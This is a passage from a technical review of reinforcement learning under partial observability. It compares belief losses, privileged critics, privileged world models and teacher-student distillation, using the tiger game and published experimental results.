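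Predicting further ahead helped the contrastive methods a lot. In a hilly landscape, the probe's loss on the agent's position and direction was 3.35 after training to predict one step ahead and 1.59 after training to predict up to 30 steps ahead, both with future actions. Frame prediction had a loss of 1.83 there, but it was the best method in a plain room with fixed objects, where its loss was 0.12 against 0.24 for the best contrastive method. Guo and colleagues conclude that predicting frames preserves more detail, while predicting further ahead works better when the scene is complex.

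None of the methods retained object positions that changed between episodes. Guo and colleagues suspected that the objects had too little effect on future observations, so they built two versions of a small room. Touching an object did nothing in one version, but in the other it sent the agent back to its starting point, which changed the view completely. The table shows the probe's loss on object positions.

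| Training method | Touching does nothing | Touching teleports the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Frame prediction | 0.148 | 0.108 |
| Contrastive, 30 steps | 0.168 | 0.137 |
| Contrastive with actions, 30 steps | 0.164 | 0.086 |

The memory kept the positions of objects that teleported the agent, even after the agent turned away, and also reflected where the agent had looked and found nothing. It lost objects that did nothing as soon as they were out of view.

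A self-supervised network therefore keeps a fact to the extent that the fact changes what the agent will observe. This is often sensible, but an object may be worth collecting even though it barely affects the view. So an agent that has to act well must also predict rewards, as the theorem requires.

### Newer comparisons

Allchin's hidden machines clearly show the dependence on observations. About half of the symbols that drive the basic machines are random. Training the network to predict these symbols did not help on two simple counting tasks and sometimes lowered reward.

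Allchin then added a channel that shows one extra symbol per step. In a certain fraction of steps the symbol identifies the machine's state, and otherwise it is random. The network trained to predict the symbol before seeing it. The table gives results for the k = 5 counter, with the probe's margin measured as in the previous section.

| Channel and training | Share of best possible success | Probe's margin |
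|---|---|---|
| Never shows the state, with prediction loss | 0.50 | 14 points |
| Shows it in 10% of steps, without prediction loss | 0.90 | 38 points |
| Shows it in 10% of steps, with prediction loss | 0.93 | 47 points |

The margin with the state label was also about 47 points, so label-free training did just as well once the observations revealed the state one time in ten. Most of the gain came from the better observations. The prediction loss mattered more on sequences of 65 to 128 symbols, far longer than any in training, where it raised success from 0.61 to 0.80. A target that identifies the state 10% of the time is in effect an occasional state label, so it is not surprising that it works.

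The same reasoning explains a well-known success of self-supervision that Allchin cites. Othello-GPT, a transformer, learned to represent the Othello board just by predicting the next move. The legal moves depend on the whole board, so the network cannot predict them well without tracking it. By contrast, the random symbols in Allchin's basic machines don't depend on the state at all.

Two studies of walking robots also favour privileged targets, although neither is a clean test. *PvP* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated humanoid with 31 joints to follow speed commands and copy recorded human movements. Its method encodes each moment twice, once with privileged facts such as the robot's speed and once with those facts set to zero, and trains the two encodings to match. The paper compared this method with three self-supervised losses, which reconstruct the input, predict future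 internal states, or match two altered copies of the same input. On speed commands, the privileged method learned much faster than plain reinforcement learning, while the others helped only slightly. It also did best at copying movements, where the reconstruction loss did worse than no extra loss. All the agents had a privileged critic, so the experiment measures what privileged targets add to such a critic.

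In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained legged robots to climb stairs and cross rough ground without cameras. Their recurrent network learned to predict the robot's physical state and the terrain at the next step. The highest average terrain difficulty it reached was 15% above that of DreamWaQ, the strongest other method without terrain sensors. DreamWaQ predicts the next observation, but it also learns to estimate the robot's speed and passes those estimates to the policy. The two methods differ in more than their prediction targets, so the 15% can't all be credited to state labels.

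Agents with world models give the most mixed results. Lambrechts and colleagues compared Dreamer with their Informed Dreamer, which predicts privileged information, using four runs per task. Informed Dreamer had higher final returns on 15 of 18 control tasks in which the agent could sense only velocities, but lower final returns on 12 of 18 similar tasks in which the agent saw images that went blank half the time. They suggest that some of the privileged information was irrelevant and hurt performance. In *PIGDreamer*'s experiments, reconstructing privileged information improved safe navigation only marginally, and on some tasks it did worse than using no privileged information.

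Much of the recent work on self-supervision doesn't include a comparison with state labels. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) replaces Dreamer's image reconstruction with prediction of the next observation's encoding. Its agent beat DreamerV3 and two agents that don't reconstruct images on navigation tasks that require memory. This shows that self-supervised methods have improved since Moreno and colleagues' comparison, but all four agents learn from observations and rewards, so it doesn't show how much of the gap with state labels remains. There also seems to be no matched comparison between state labels and transformers that predict their own hidden states, and nobody appears to have compared the calibration of beliefs learned with and without state labels on problems where the exact belief is known.

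### When each approach works better

State labels are most useful when the agent must remember something long before it affects an observation or a reward. For example, Believer learned from labels to remember the sphinx's answer. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent trained with a self-predictive loss did not identify the hidden facts that mattered for its decisions. The paper's agent instead learns by predicting answers to questions about those facts, and it is penalized for obtaining the answers.

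Labels also help when irrelevant detail fills the observations. *StarWM* (2026) tested a self-supervised world model on control tasks with distracting video in the images. Its contrastive loss, which favours features that change smoothly over time, was essential when the video frames came in random order. It made no difference when the video played normally, because a continuous video also changes smoothly. Nothing in the observations marks such a video as irrelevant, so the network needs some other signal, such as reward. A label that lists the robot's position and speed avoids this problem, but a badly chosen label can recreate it, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment where the belief network had to predict a raw image of the whole state.

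Self-supervision has the advantage whenever the simulator is missing or wrong. A robot can keep predicting its own sensor readings after deployment, when there are no labels. It also learns about properties the designer left out of the labels. If the labels include the slope and friction of the ground but not its springiness, the belief loss will not teach the robot to notice springiness. Joint readings depend on springiness, though, so training a network to predict them can teach it to. Adding more labels does not always solve the problem. *SLR* (2024), which trains four-legged robots without privileged information, points out that estimating many privileged quantities on complex terrain is difficult.

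Self-supervision doesn't provide a belief that people can read. The memory may contain the tiger's location, but people need labelled examples to find it, like those Guo and colleagues used for their probes.

### Combining the two

Because the approaches have different weaknesses, some agents use both. The simplest way to combine them is to predict the observation and the hidden facts together, which satisfies the condition in Lambrechts and colleagues' theorem. *JEPLO* (2026) uses separate networks for a legged robot with a laser scanner. A self-predictive model learns to summarize the scans. A teacher network receives the privileged state and a map of the nearby ground and produces a short code, which a student network learns to reproduce from the summary and the robot's sense of its own body. The robot runs only the student and the self-predictive model.

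A simulator can also help without supplying state labels. In *UWM-JEPA*, the model's predictions had become insensitive to the agent's actions. Training it on simulated outcomes of actions the agent did not take restored that sensitivity. The model then solved a task that depended on a hidden velocity, while a comparable recurrent model did no better than always giving the most common answer.

Another possibility is to train with labels in a simulator and then adapt with observations in the real world. In the earlier example, the tiger in the real building is on the left 80% of the time, compared with half the time in the simulator. An agent trained in the simulator expects the first growl to come from the left in 50% of games, but the real figure is 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 71%. A loss on predicted growls would push the network to correct this error, even if nobody looked behind the doors.

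This second stage can change the memory without updating the head that reads out the tiger's location, and no labels remain to correct that head. The agent might then predict growls better but report its belief less accurately. One safeguard is to compute the growl prediction from the reported belief, using the formula for q, so that any correction has to pass through the belief. This works only if growls are as reliable in the building as in the simulator. If they are not, the network may treat a change in the agent's hearing as a change in the tiger's habits.

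## How does it differ from giving the true state to a critic or a world model?

Privileged critics and privileged world models also use the true state in training, but differently from a belief loss. A privileged critic uses it to score the agent's actions, so the agent still has to learn from reward what to remember. A privileged world model uses it to learn the simulation in which the agent practises. Some of these world models also train the agent's memory directly, which brings them close to a belief loss.

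### A critic that knows more than the actor

Actor-critic algorithms train the actor by comparing the outcome of each action with V, the critic's estimate of future reward:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. If δ is positive, the action turned out better than the critic estimated, and the algorithm makes the actor more likely to repeat it in that situation. If δ is negative, the algorithm makes the action less likely. The critic is used only during training, so it can use information that the actor will never have.

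Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, used this freedom to train a robot arm. Their critic received the simulator's full state, including the positions and speeds of the arm and a block, while their actor received only camera images. In simulation, this worked much better than giving images to both networks. When the researchers ran the policies on a real arm without any real-world training, the arm picked up, pushed and moved a block in all five attempts at each task, whereas policies trained with an image-based critic failed every time. Success on the real arm also fell to zero without randomizing the textures, lighting and camera position in the simulator, or without relabelling failed attempts with goals the arm had happened to reach.

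Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, point out that each image in these tasks shows nearly the whole workspace, so the image and the state contain the same information in different forms. A critic given the state doesn't have to learn to extract that information from images. The problem is harder when the agent has to remember past observations.

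### Why the state alone is not enough

In the Heaven-Hell tasks that Baisero and Amato used, an agent must choose between two exits, heaven and hell, and a priest elsewhere in the maze can tell it which is which. Suppose heaven is worth 1 and hell −1, and the agent is at the fork. If it has visited the priest, it will choose correctly and get 1, but otherwise it will guess and get 0 on average. The true state, meaning the agent's position and the location of heaven, is the same in both cases, so if they are equally common, a critic that receives only the state will learn a value of 0.5 for both.

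This critic gives the agent no credit for visiting the priest. Suppose the round trip from the fork takes ten steps, each with a reward of −0.01, and there is no discounting. When the algorithm adds up δ over the trip, the intermediate values cancel and leave the rewards plus the change in value from start to finish. The state critic gives −0.1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.1, a small loss, while the correct values give −0.1 + 1 − 0 = 0.9. This bias comes from using the critic's estimate in place of future reward. An algorithm that used the actual reward at the end of the episode would avoid it, but its training signal would be much noisier.

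Baisero and Amato prove the general result with two histories that produce the same belief but different actions. In the tiger game, hearing one growl from the left and hearing growls from the left, left and right both give a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. An agent partway through training might open a door after the first history and listen after the second, in which case the two histories have different values. Averaging a state critic's estimates over the belief gives the same number for both, so the estimate must be wrong for at least one of them.

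The value of a state may not be well defined. It is an average over the histories that could have led to the state, but those histories can have any length, and nothing fixes how often each occurs. The 0.5 in the example came from assuming that the agent had visited the priest before half of its arrivals at the fork. The critic's target changes as the agent's behaviour changes.

### Adding the history

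Baisero and Amato's correction is a critic that receives both the history h and the state s. The history determines how the agent will behave, and the state determines how the environment will respond. Averaged over the belief, this critic's values equal the value of the history:

V(h) = Σₛ b(s) V(h, s)

For example, the agent opens the right door after two growls from the left. The history-state value is 10 if the tiger is on the left and −100 if it is on the right. Weighting these values by the exact belief, which puts the tiger on the left with probability of about 0.97, gives the earlier figure of 6.7. The actor's update multiplies the critic's estimate by a factor that depends only on the history and the action. Over many games with the same history, only the average estimate matters, so using the state does not bias the update.

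Baisero and Amato compared the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs per method. The state critic was competitive on only one task. It failed completely on four, learned poor behaviour on two, and collapsed partway through training on the last. The history-state critic was among the best methods on all eight tasks, and on both Heaven-Hell tasks it was the only one that learned to solve the problem. In the larger of those two tasks, its estimates at the fork were higher if the agent had visited the priest, while the state critic's were the same either way.

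The history-state critic needs its own recurrent network to read the history, separate from the actor's. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero et al., 2026) proves that the critic can use the actor's memory instead, provided it also has the true state. The memory determines the probabilities of the next action. The state and the action determine those of the next state, which in turn determines those of the next observation. The old memory, the action and the new observation then determine the new memory. The same steps repeat from then on, so the rest of the history cannot affect the expected reward. The memory alone would not be enough, because histories that leave the same memory can imply different probabilities for the true state.

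Louette and colleagues compared critics in a simulated chase between two small drones, in which the pursuer used a camera and had ten seconds to get within 20 cm of the other drone. Over 20 runs, the critic that used the actor's memory did at least as well as one with its own recurrent network, and it learned faster. A state-only critic did equally well in an open arena and slightly worse in one with a wall that could hide the evader, so its bias may matter little when little of the state is hidden. Puzzlingly, a critic that received the state, the current image and the last action never produced a useful policy. Louette and colleagues attribute this to its lack of memory, but the state-only critic worked without memory too.

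### Why the state helps at all

The correct value for training the actor is V(h), which depends on the state only through the belief. Baisero therefore asks why the true state should help the critic, and proposes four mechanisms that could operate together:

- **Information.** The state contains facts missing from the history, so the critic can judge each action more precisely. This would matter most when a lot is hidden.
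- **A feature of the history.** The true state is a sample from the belief, so it gives the critic a rough summary of the history that the critic would otherwise have to learn. This is most plausible when little is hidden.
- **Exploration.** Using the state adds noise to the actor's updates, and more noise when the agent is more uncertain. That noise may push the agent out of a mediocre strategy.
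- **Bootstrapping.** A single state is easier to learn from than a long history, so the critic becomes useful sooner and the actor can start improving.

Baisero and Amato had already argued against the first explanation. The actor's update needs V(h), which already contains the right information, and in theory any state drawn from the belief would do as well as the true one. One of several tests Baisero plans would check this. After one growl from the left, the critic would receive a tiger location drawn at random, "left" 85% of the time, instead of the real one. If the critic still learned as quickly, the benefit could not come from knowing where the tiger really was. Another test would add noise of a similar size to a critic that receives only the history. Equally good results would support the exploration explanation.

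*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) gives a mathematical answer for agents with imperfect memories, which can treat different situations as the same (aliasing). Its example is a variant of the tiger game in which the doors have labels and the treasure is always on the left. Both rooms are dark, and an agent that enters one stays there, earning 1 per step in the treasure room and nothing in the other.

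Suppose the agent remembers only its latest observation and always enters. With a discount factor of 0.9, standing at the left door is worth 9 and at the right door 0. A critic that relies on the agent's memory estimates both from the value of being in the dark, which averages 5 if the two rooms are equally common. It therefore gives both doors a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A critic given the true state can tell the two dark rooms apart, so it learns the correct values.

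Lambrechts and colleagues derive an upper limit on the critic's error after a given amount of training, both for a critic that sees the state and for one that doesn't. Both limits include three terms, which reflect limited training, the limits of a linear critic, and a mismatch between the situations the critic trains on and those it uses for its estimates. Without the state, there is a fourth term, proportional to the gap between the belief given the full history and the belief given only the agent's memory, so it is zero if the memory preserves the belief. A belief loss would shrink this term by improving the memory, while a privileged critic removes it even if the memory stays poor. Cai and colleagues' analysis, described earlier, shows that a related algorithm needs few samples, but it does not directly compare critics with and without the state.

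The analysis assumes that the memory follows a fixed rule instead of being learned, and that both networks are linear. The error bound for the state-based critic also has a drawback, because the critic's scores vary with facts the actor cannot observe and the actor's update may fit them less well. A smaller error bound does not guarantee a smaller error in every task.

### When averaging goes wrong

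The state-based scores average out because the usual actor update is linear in them. Some algorithms apply a nonlinear function to the scores first. Advantage-weighted regression, for example, trains the actor to repeat actions, weighting each by exp(A/β), where A is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour and β is a constant. Lambrechts notes that privileged and ordinary critics give different objectives with these algorithms, and sees this as another reason to use privileged critics.

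In the tiger game, state-based weights can push the agent to open a door without listening first. Consider a single game without discounting, in which the agent usually waits for a lead of two growls. At the start, its situation is worth about 4. Opening a door immediately earns 10 or −100 with equal probability, so A is 6 or −104. With β = 5, the weights are 3.3 and practically zero, which average 1.7. Listening, the agent's usual choice, has a weight of only 1. Averaging the two outcomes before applying the exponential gives A = −49 and a weight near zero, which correctly discourages opening a door immediately.

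### A critic with part of the state

*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Lambrechts et al., 2025) proves that a critic can use any signal that depends on the state, as long as it also receives the history. As with the full state, averaging over the possible signals gives back V(h). Louette and colleagues' shortcut of using only the actor's memory in place of the history relies on the full state, so it doesn't apply here.

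On six of the navigation tasks, Ebi and colleagues gave the critic only a small extra signal: the distance to the target in two tasks, the agent's speed in one, and a wider view of the surroundings in the other three. On some tasks, their agent learned faster than one trained with a full-state critic, and on Car-Flag, where the signal was speed, it beat every other method. The full-state critic did slightly better on Heaven-Hell.

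If any signal is valid, designers need a way to choose among them, and Ebi and colleagues propose two tests. The first runs before training, on episodes collected by any policy, even a random one. It predicts both the future reward and the signal from the history and the action, then checks whether the two sets of errors are related. If they are, the signal contains information about future reward that the history does not. To judge whether the relation could be a coincidence, the test shuffles the errors between episodes and repeats the measurement. The test can miss a useful signal, because a signal can matter even when the errors are unrelated by this measure.

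The second test trains one critic with the signal and one without, and compares their errors in predicting reward. In one experiment, the state had five features, the agent observed the first two, and only the last two noticeably affected reward. Giving the critic the last two features lowered its squared error by 0.064, while giving it all five lowered the error by 0.056. The irrelevant third feature therefore did not help and may have hurt, although the difference is well within the variation between runs. A critic given only the two features the agent already observed did slightly worse than one with no signal.

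### World models trained on privileged information

In the informed POMDP of Lambrechts and colleagues, some information i about each state is available during training, and the observation depends on the state only through i. A designer can always meet this condition by defining i as the observation plus whatever extra facts are available. These extra facts can range from one additional sensor reading to the full state.

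The Informed Dreamer predicts the next privileged information instead of the next observation. When the agent practises inside the model, it uses compressed internal states in place of observations, so it never has to reconstruct an image. At execution, the agent computes the same kind of internal state from its real observations. The prediction loss trains the memory that the policy uses, so it is close to a belief loss, but it also teaches the model how the environment will change.

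Predicting privileged information helped the Informed Dreamer on many tasks and hurt it on some, especially those with flickering images (see the previous section). The *Reinformed Dreamer* study offers a partial explanation. The Informed Dreamer's encoder, the network that compresses what the agent has just observed, does not receive the privileged information. If an observation contains no information about a hidden fact, the model cannot work out the fact's actual value. Its predictions are Gaussians of fixed width, so the best it can do is output the average, as with squared error. But the guarantee that privileged prediction is enough for acting well requires the whole distribution.

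Lambrechts and colleagues fix this by adding a second encoder that does receive the privileged information during training. This encoder helps train the world model and guides the ordinary encoder, which is the only one the agent uses at execution. Across several groups of tasks, the new agent learned at least as fast as earlier privileged versions of Dreamer and improved on plain Dreamer more consistently.

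*Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Springer and colleagues, 2024) extends privileged simulation with Scaffolder, a method that uses extra sensors to train the world model, the critic and the network that estimates rewards. The final policy runs without those sensors. The tasks include making robots jump hurdles without vision and controlling robot hands that have touch sensors only during training. Scaffolder beat earlier methods, and its policies often performed about as well as policies that kept the extra sensors.

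This approach takes a lot of computation because Scaffolder has two world models, one with the privileged sensors and one without. To simulate each step, it predicts the next situation with the privileged model, converts that prediction into what the agent would observe, and feeds that to the ordinary model to update the agent's memory. The Reinformed Dreamer was designed to avoid the second model and this conversion.

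### How these methods differ from a belief loss

| Method | How the state reaches the agent's memory | Main sources of error | What training must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief loss | Directly, as a prediction target at each step | Irrelevant labels, a poorly chosen loss, data from a policy that sees the state | The true state, a chosen part of it, or the exact belief |
| Privileged critic | Indirectly, through scores for the agent's actions | Leaving out the history, or a nonlinear use of the scores | Any signal that depends on the state |
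| Informed Dreamer | Directly, as a prediction target for the world model | Irrelevant information, predictions that collapse to an average | Information that includes the observation |
| Scaffolder | Indirectly, through better simulated experience | Errors in two world models and in the conversion between them | Extra sensor readings or other state information |

The difference between a critic and a belief loss is clearest when the agent has not yet found a good strategy. When an agent in the tiger game only listens, a belief loss still teaches it to count growls. A privileged critic doesn't, because the value is −1/(1 − γ) wherever the tiger is, so even a perfect critic gives δ = 0 at every step. This may partly explain why Nguyen and colleagues' agents with privileged critics did badly on the robot tasks while those with a belief loss succeeded.

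A critic can learn to ignore irrelevant parts of the state, although Ebi and colleagues' results suggest that they can still hinder learning. An agent trained with a belief loss has to predict every label, relevant or not. But errors in a critic are more dangerous. A bad label can waste capacity or distort the features the policy uses, but the reward still determines which actions are good. A biased critic gives wrong estimates of how good actions are, as it did when visiting the priest appeared to be a waste of time.

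Lambrechts and colleagues criticise Nguyen and colleagues' method for assuming that the exact belief is available in training. The criticism applies only to methods that train on exact beliefs, since an agent can also learn the correct belief from sampled true states. A critic given the true state never needs the belief, but training with one doesn't produce a belief that people can read without a probe.

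A designer can combine state prediction with a privileged critic. Pinto and colleagues did so in 2017, adding a squared-error loss that trained one layer of the actor to predict the full state. Squared error was a reasonable choice because the images left little uncertainty about the state. The extra loss clearly sped up learning on the two simpler simulated tasks and made it steadier on the robot arm's picking task.

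## What goes wrong when the agent copies a teacher that sees the true state?

An agent that copies a teacher learns to do what the teacher would do on average across the states the agent cannot tell apart. If the teacher sees the true state, that average can be a bad policy, even when the teacher is perfect and the copy is as close as possible. In the tiger game, copying such a teacher produces an agent that opens a door at random. Copying works well when the agent can work out from its history what the teacher sees.

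### Learning by cheating

In teacher–student training, also called distillation, designers first train a teacher that receives the true state, which makes the task fully observable. They then train a student, which receives only observations, to copy the teacher's actions.

*Learning by Cheating*, a 2019 paper on autonomous driving by Dian Chen, Brady Zhou, Vladlen Koltun and Philipp Krähenbühl, gave the approach one of its names. As Robert and Qader (2026) describe it in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a teacher agent "cheated" by learning to drive from the exact layout of the scene, and a student agent with only a camera learned to imitate it. This separates learning to act from learning to see, because the teacher doesn't have to recognise cars in images and the student doesn't have to learn to drive by trial and error. According to Robert and Qader, the method worked because the student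 could recover from the image what the teacher knew.

In behaviour cloning, the student learns from recordings of the teacher acting. Small mistakes can then take the student into situations that the recordings don't cover. The teacher's actions also reveal what it saw, which misleads the student in the same way as it misleads a belief network trained on data from a policy that sees the state. DAgger avoids both problems by letting the student act while the teacher labels every situation the student reaches with the action the teacher would take there. It doesn't solve the deeper problem that the labels depend on something the student cannot see.

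### The best possible copy

Let b be the correct belief after a history h, let π_T(a | s) be the probability that the teacher takes action a in state s, and let π(a | h) be the student's probability of taking it. The student trains on the log loss, with the teacher's action as the label. As with state labels, the loss is lowest when the student outputs the true distribution of the labels, given the history. Here that distribution is

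π̄(a | h) = Σₛ b(s) π_T(a | s)

which is the teacher's behaviour averaged over the belief. To see how much loss remains, write ln(π_T / π) as ln(π_T / π̄) + ln(π̄ / π) and average over states and actions. The average divergence between teacher and student splits into two parts:

Σₛ b(s) KL(π_T(· | s) ‖ π(· | h)) = I(A; S | h) + KL(π̄ ‖ π)

Training can reduce the second part to zero. The first part does not contain the student's policy. It is the mutual information between the teacher's action A and the true state S, given the history, which measures how much an observer with the student's history would learn about the state by seeing the teacher's action. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) introduced the term "imitation gap" for the resulting mismatch between teacher and student.

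The gap is zero if the history determines the state, or if the teacher acts the same way in all the states that the student cannot tell apart. A teacher can therefore see much more than the student and still be easy to copy, as long as the extra information doesn't change its actions.

### Copying the tiger teacher

A teacher that sees the tiger opens the other door at once and earns 10 in every game. It never listens, because it already knows where the tiger is. At the start of a game the student's belief is 0.5 for each side, so the averaged teacher opens each door half the time and never listens. A student that copies it earns an average of −45 per game, no better than an untrained agent that opens doors at random. The student's loss levels off at ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, because the teacher's action completely reveals the tiger's location. More data or a larger network would not help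 a student at this level, because it has already learned everything it can from copying.

Compare an agent that listens until the growls from one side outnumber the others by two. Two growls in a row agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and otherwise they cancel and the count starts again. The agent therefore listens 2 / 0.745 ≈ 2.7 times on average, and then opens the safe door with probability 0.97. Ignoring discounting, it expects

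0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 − 2.7 ≈ 4

The copy loses about 49 more per game than this agent, although its teacher plays perfectly.

Averaging also hurts the student after it has gathered evidence. If the student were forced to listen and heard two growls from the left, it would open the right door 97% of the time and the left door 3% of the time, in proportion to its belief. That earns about 3.6 on average, whereas always opening the right door earns 6.7. A designer could remove this fault by making the student always take its most probable action, but the student would still never listen, because the averaged teacher gives listening zero probability at every belief.

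### Why a belief loss avoids the error

Like the copying loss, a belief loss has a remainder of 0.69 nats before the first growl, and in both cases the remainder doesn't change which output is best. The best output for the belief loss is the correct belief, 0.5 for each side, while for copying it is a mixture of the actions that would be right if the agent could see the state.

An agent with the correct belief can look for the action with the highest average value, Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a), where b(s) is the probability it assigns to state s and Q(s, a) is the expected future reward of action a in that state. The teacher instead finds the best action in each state separately, and an agent that copies it learns an average of those choices. Listening is the best choice for an agent that doesn't know which state it is in, but the teacher never chooses it because it isn't the best action in any single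 state. The belief loss trains only the agent's belief, and the agent then learns from reward that listening is worthwhile.

The drawback is that the agent must still learn to act from reward, which can be slow or fail when rewards are rare. A teacher avoids this by showing the agent what to do, so copying is attractive when the gap is small.

### When copying beats reinforcement learning

*To Distill or Decide?* examines how large the gap is likely to be in tasks such as robot walking, where observations reveal most of the state. It measures uncertainty as one minus the probability of the most likely state. In the tiger game, this uncertainty is 0.5 at the start and 0.03 after two growls from the same side. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, the averaged teacher's return is lower than the real teacher's by at most twice the sum of these uncertainties over the episode.

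How far the agent falls short of the teacher over an episode depends on whether the environment changes predictably. In the paper's theoretical model, each observation identifies the state with probability at least 1 − δ and can otherwise be misleading. If the state changes deterministically, the agent can combine old and new observations, and its uncertainty shrinks exponentially. The total shortfall is proportional to δ, however long the episode lasts. If the state changes at random, old observations go out of date and new uncertainty appears at every step. In the worst case, the shortfall grows with δ times the number of steps, and a longer memory doesn't reduce it. With δ = 0.05, an episode of 100 steps would contain about five misleading observations. Reinforcement learning can cope with that worst case, because reward teaches the agent which action is best on average.

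Experiments on simulated walking bodies agreed with the theory. The teacher saw the full state and the student saw the last three observations. Without random disturbances, copying with DAgger gave the best final policy on all three tasks, including the difficult humanoid and dog, and learned faster than reinforcement learning from observations. Behaviour cloning did comparably well only on the easier walker. As more random noise was added to the motors of the humanoid and the dog, the advantage of reinforcement learning over copying generally increased. Letting the student see more past observations sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help copying.

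The teacher that performs best is not always the best one to copy. When the motor noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, students did better if they copied teachers trained with more noise than that, substantially so for the humanoid and modestly for the dog. A teacher trained with more noise tends to act similarly in similar states, so confusing two nearby states hurts its student's performance less. The effect disappeared when there was no noise. Cai and colleagues had already proved that copying is efficient when the history determines the state, and these results show that it can remain competitive when the history almost determines it.

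The theory assumes that each observation is informative whatever the agent does, which is false in the tiger game. The tiger never moves during a game, so the environment is as predictable as possible, but the agent gets evidence only by taking an action that reduces its reward. The experiments did not cover tasks of this kind.

### Copying only where the student can

One remedy is to have the student copy the teacher only where the student's own observations are enough to do so. ADVISOR, the method in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, combines a copying loss with a reinforcement learning loss and changes their relative weight from situation to situation. To set the weight, it trains a second policy by copying alone. Where that policy still disagrees with the teacher, the teacher is probably using hidden information, so the copying loss gets a low weight and the student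 learns mostly from reward.

On the first move of the tiger game, the second policy would learn to open each door half the time. The teacher is certain which door to open, so the two policies would differ widely, and the agent would learn this move from reward and could discover listening. After two growls from the left, the second policy would open the right door 97% of the time, close to what the teacher does in most games. Copying would then get a high weight, and the agent would learn from the teacher which door to open.

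Across thirteen tasks and more than six billion training steps, ADVISOR did better than copying alone, reinforcement learning alone, and simple combinations of the two. Most of the tasks involved navigation, where a program can quickly compute the shortest path for the teacher to follow, and the paper leaves other areas, such as robot manipulation and language, to future work. The method also doesn't make exploration easier. Where the copying weight is low, the agent has to find the information-gathering action by itself.

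### Changing the teacher instead

A second remedy prevents the teacher from using information the student cannot recover. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) trains one encoder for the teacher's observations and another for the student's. A contrastive loss pushes the two encodings of the same moment together and the encodings of different moments apart. Information that only the teacher has cannot help match the two, so the encodings tend to leave it out. A single policy then learns from reward using the teacher's encodings and runs on the student's at execution.

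One of their tasks, Corners, resembles the tiger game without any growls. The agent starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and has 60 steps to reach a target corner, which only the teacher can see. A good student would visit the corners in turn, which takes at most 28 steps. In TunnelVision, the student sees only the three cells in front of it and must turn to look for obstacles, while the teacher sees all the cells around it and never needs to turn. The other two tasks are CollectHealth, a three-dimensional navigation game, and QuarterCheetah, in which the agent controls a simulated running body from partly masked images.

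The table shows how the students performed, averaged over five training runs. The first three columns are success rates and the last is the total reward per episode.

| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 | −268 |
| DAgger | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.84 | −484 |
| Penalising the teacher for actions that are hard to copy | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 721 |
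| RAIL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2,510 |
| Reinforcement learning from the student's observations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1,824 |

Behaviour cloning succeeded in Corners 24% of the time, about as often as an agent that picks one of the four corners at random, which is what the averaged teacher does. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the same information as the teacher, all the copying methods matched or nearly matched the teacher's performance, so missing information was the main cause of the failures.

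RAIL depends on preventing reward from changing the encoders. When reward could change them, the encodings began to include the teacher's private information, and the student's success in Corners fell to 0.28. When it could not, a classifier identified the target corner from the teacher's encoding 25.4% of the time, against 25% by chance, and identified the agent's own position every time.

Mammadov and colleagues do not guarantee that the student can always reproduce the teacher. Plain reinforcement learning also solved Corners and TunnelVision perfectly, so those two tasks show only that RAIL avoids the harm of copying. Its advantage over learning without a teacher appeared in the two tasks with complex observations. The same idea should carry over to the tiger game, where a teacher restricted to what the student can recover would have to learn to listen.

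### Training teacher and student together

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) addresses the gap between teacher and student by training them jointly. Its method, π-Distill, uses one language model as both. Both receive the task, but the teacher also receives information from a stronger model's successful attempt at it, such as the list of tools the stronger model used.

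The teacher is trained to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(teacher ‖ student)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Among the strategies that succeed, this favours those the student might have chosen anyway. At the same time, the student learns from the teacher's attempts, with a similar penalty. Because both roles use the same weights, improving one also changes the other. Training the teacher first and copying it afterwards did worse in the researchers' early experiments.

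Penaloza and colleagues tested the method on TravelPlanner, where a model has to plan trips that meet a list of requirements, and on the retail part of τ-Bench, where it has to help customers by using a shop's software. For Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, the success rates were:

| Training | TravelPlanner | τ-Bench retail |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 23.6% | 3.4% |
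| Reward alone | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| Imitating the stronger model's full reasoning, then reward | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| Reward, plus copying a privileged version of itself | 37.5% | 27.3% |
| π-Distill, teacher and student weighted equally | 41.1% | 30.6% |

The results are averages over three runs, and on TravelPlanner π-Distill's score varied by about seven points between runs. Penaloza and colleagues also scored each method at its best point in training, so the table would not show whether any method got worse later.

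π-Distill generally ended up performing worse when the privileged information changed the teacher's behaviour more. This fits the theory, because a larger change usually means more behaviour that the student cannot reproduce. Too small a difference between teacher and student also hurt performance. When the designers trained only the teacher's part and the hints listed only tool names, the teacher learned to ignore the hints. Teacher and student soon became identical, and the method did worse than training on reward alone.

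### A language model that copies itself

The fourth row of the table uses on-policy self-distillation. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher, which is the same model with a reference solution or a hint in its input, computes the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in that attempt. The student then trains to match those probabilities. This gives feedback on every token, whereas ordinary reward training gives one score for the whole attempt. It also doesn't need a larger model as the teacher.

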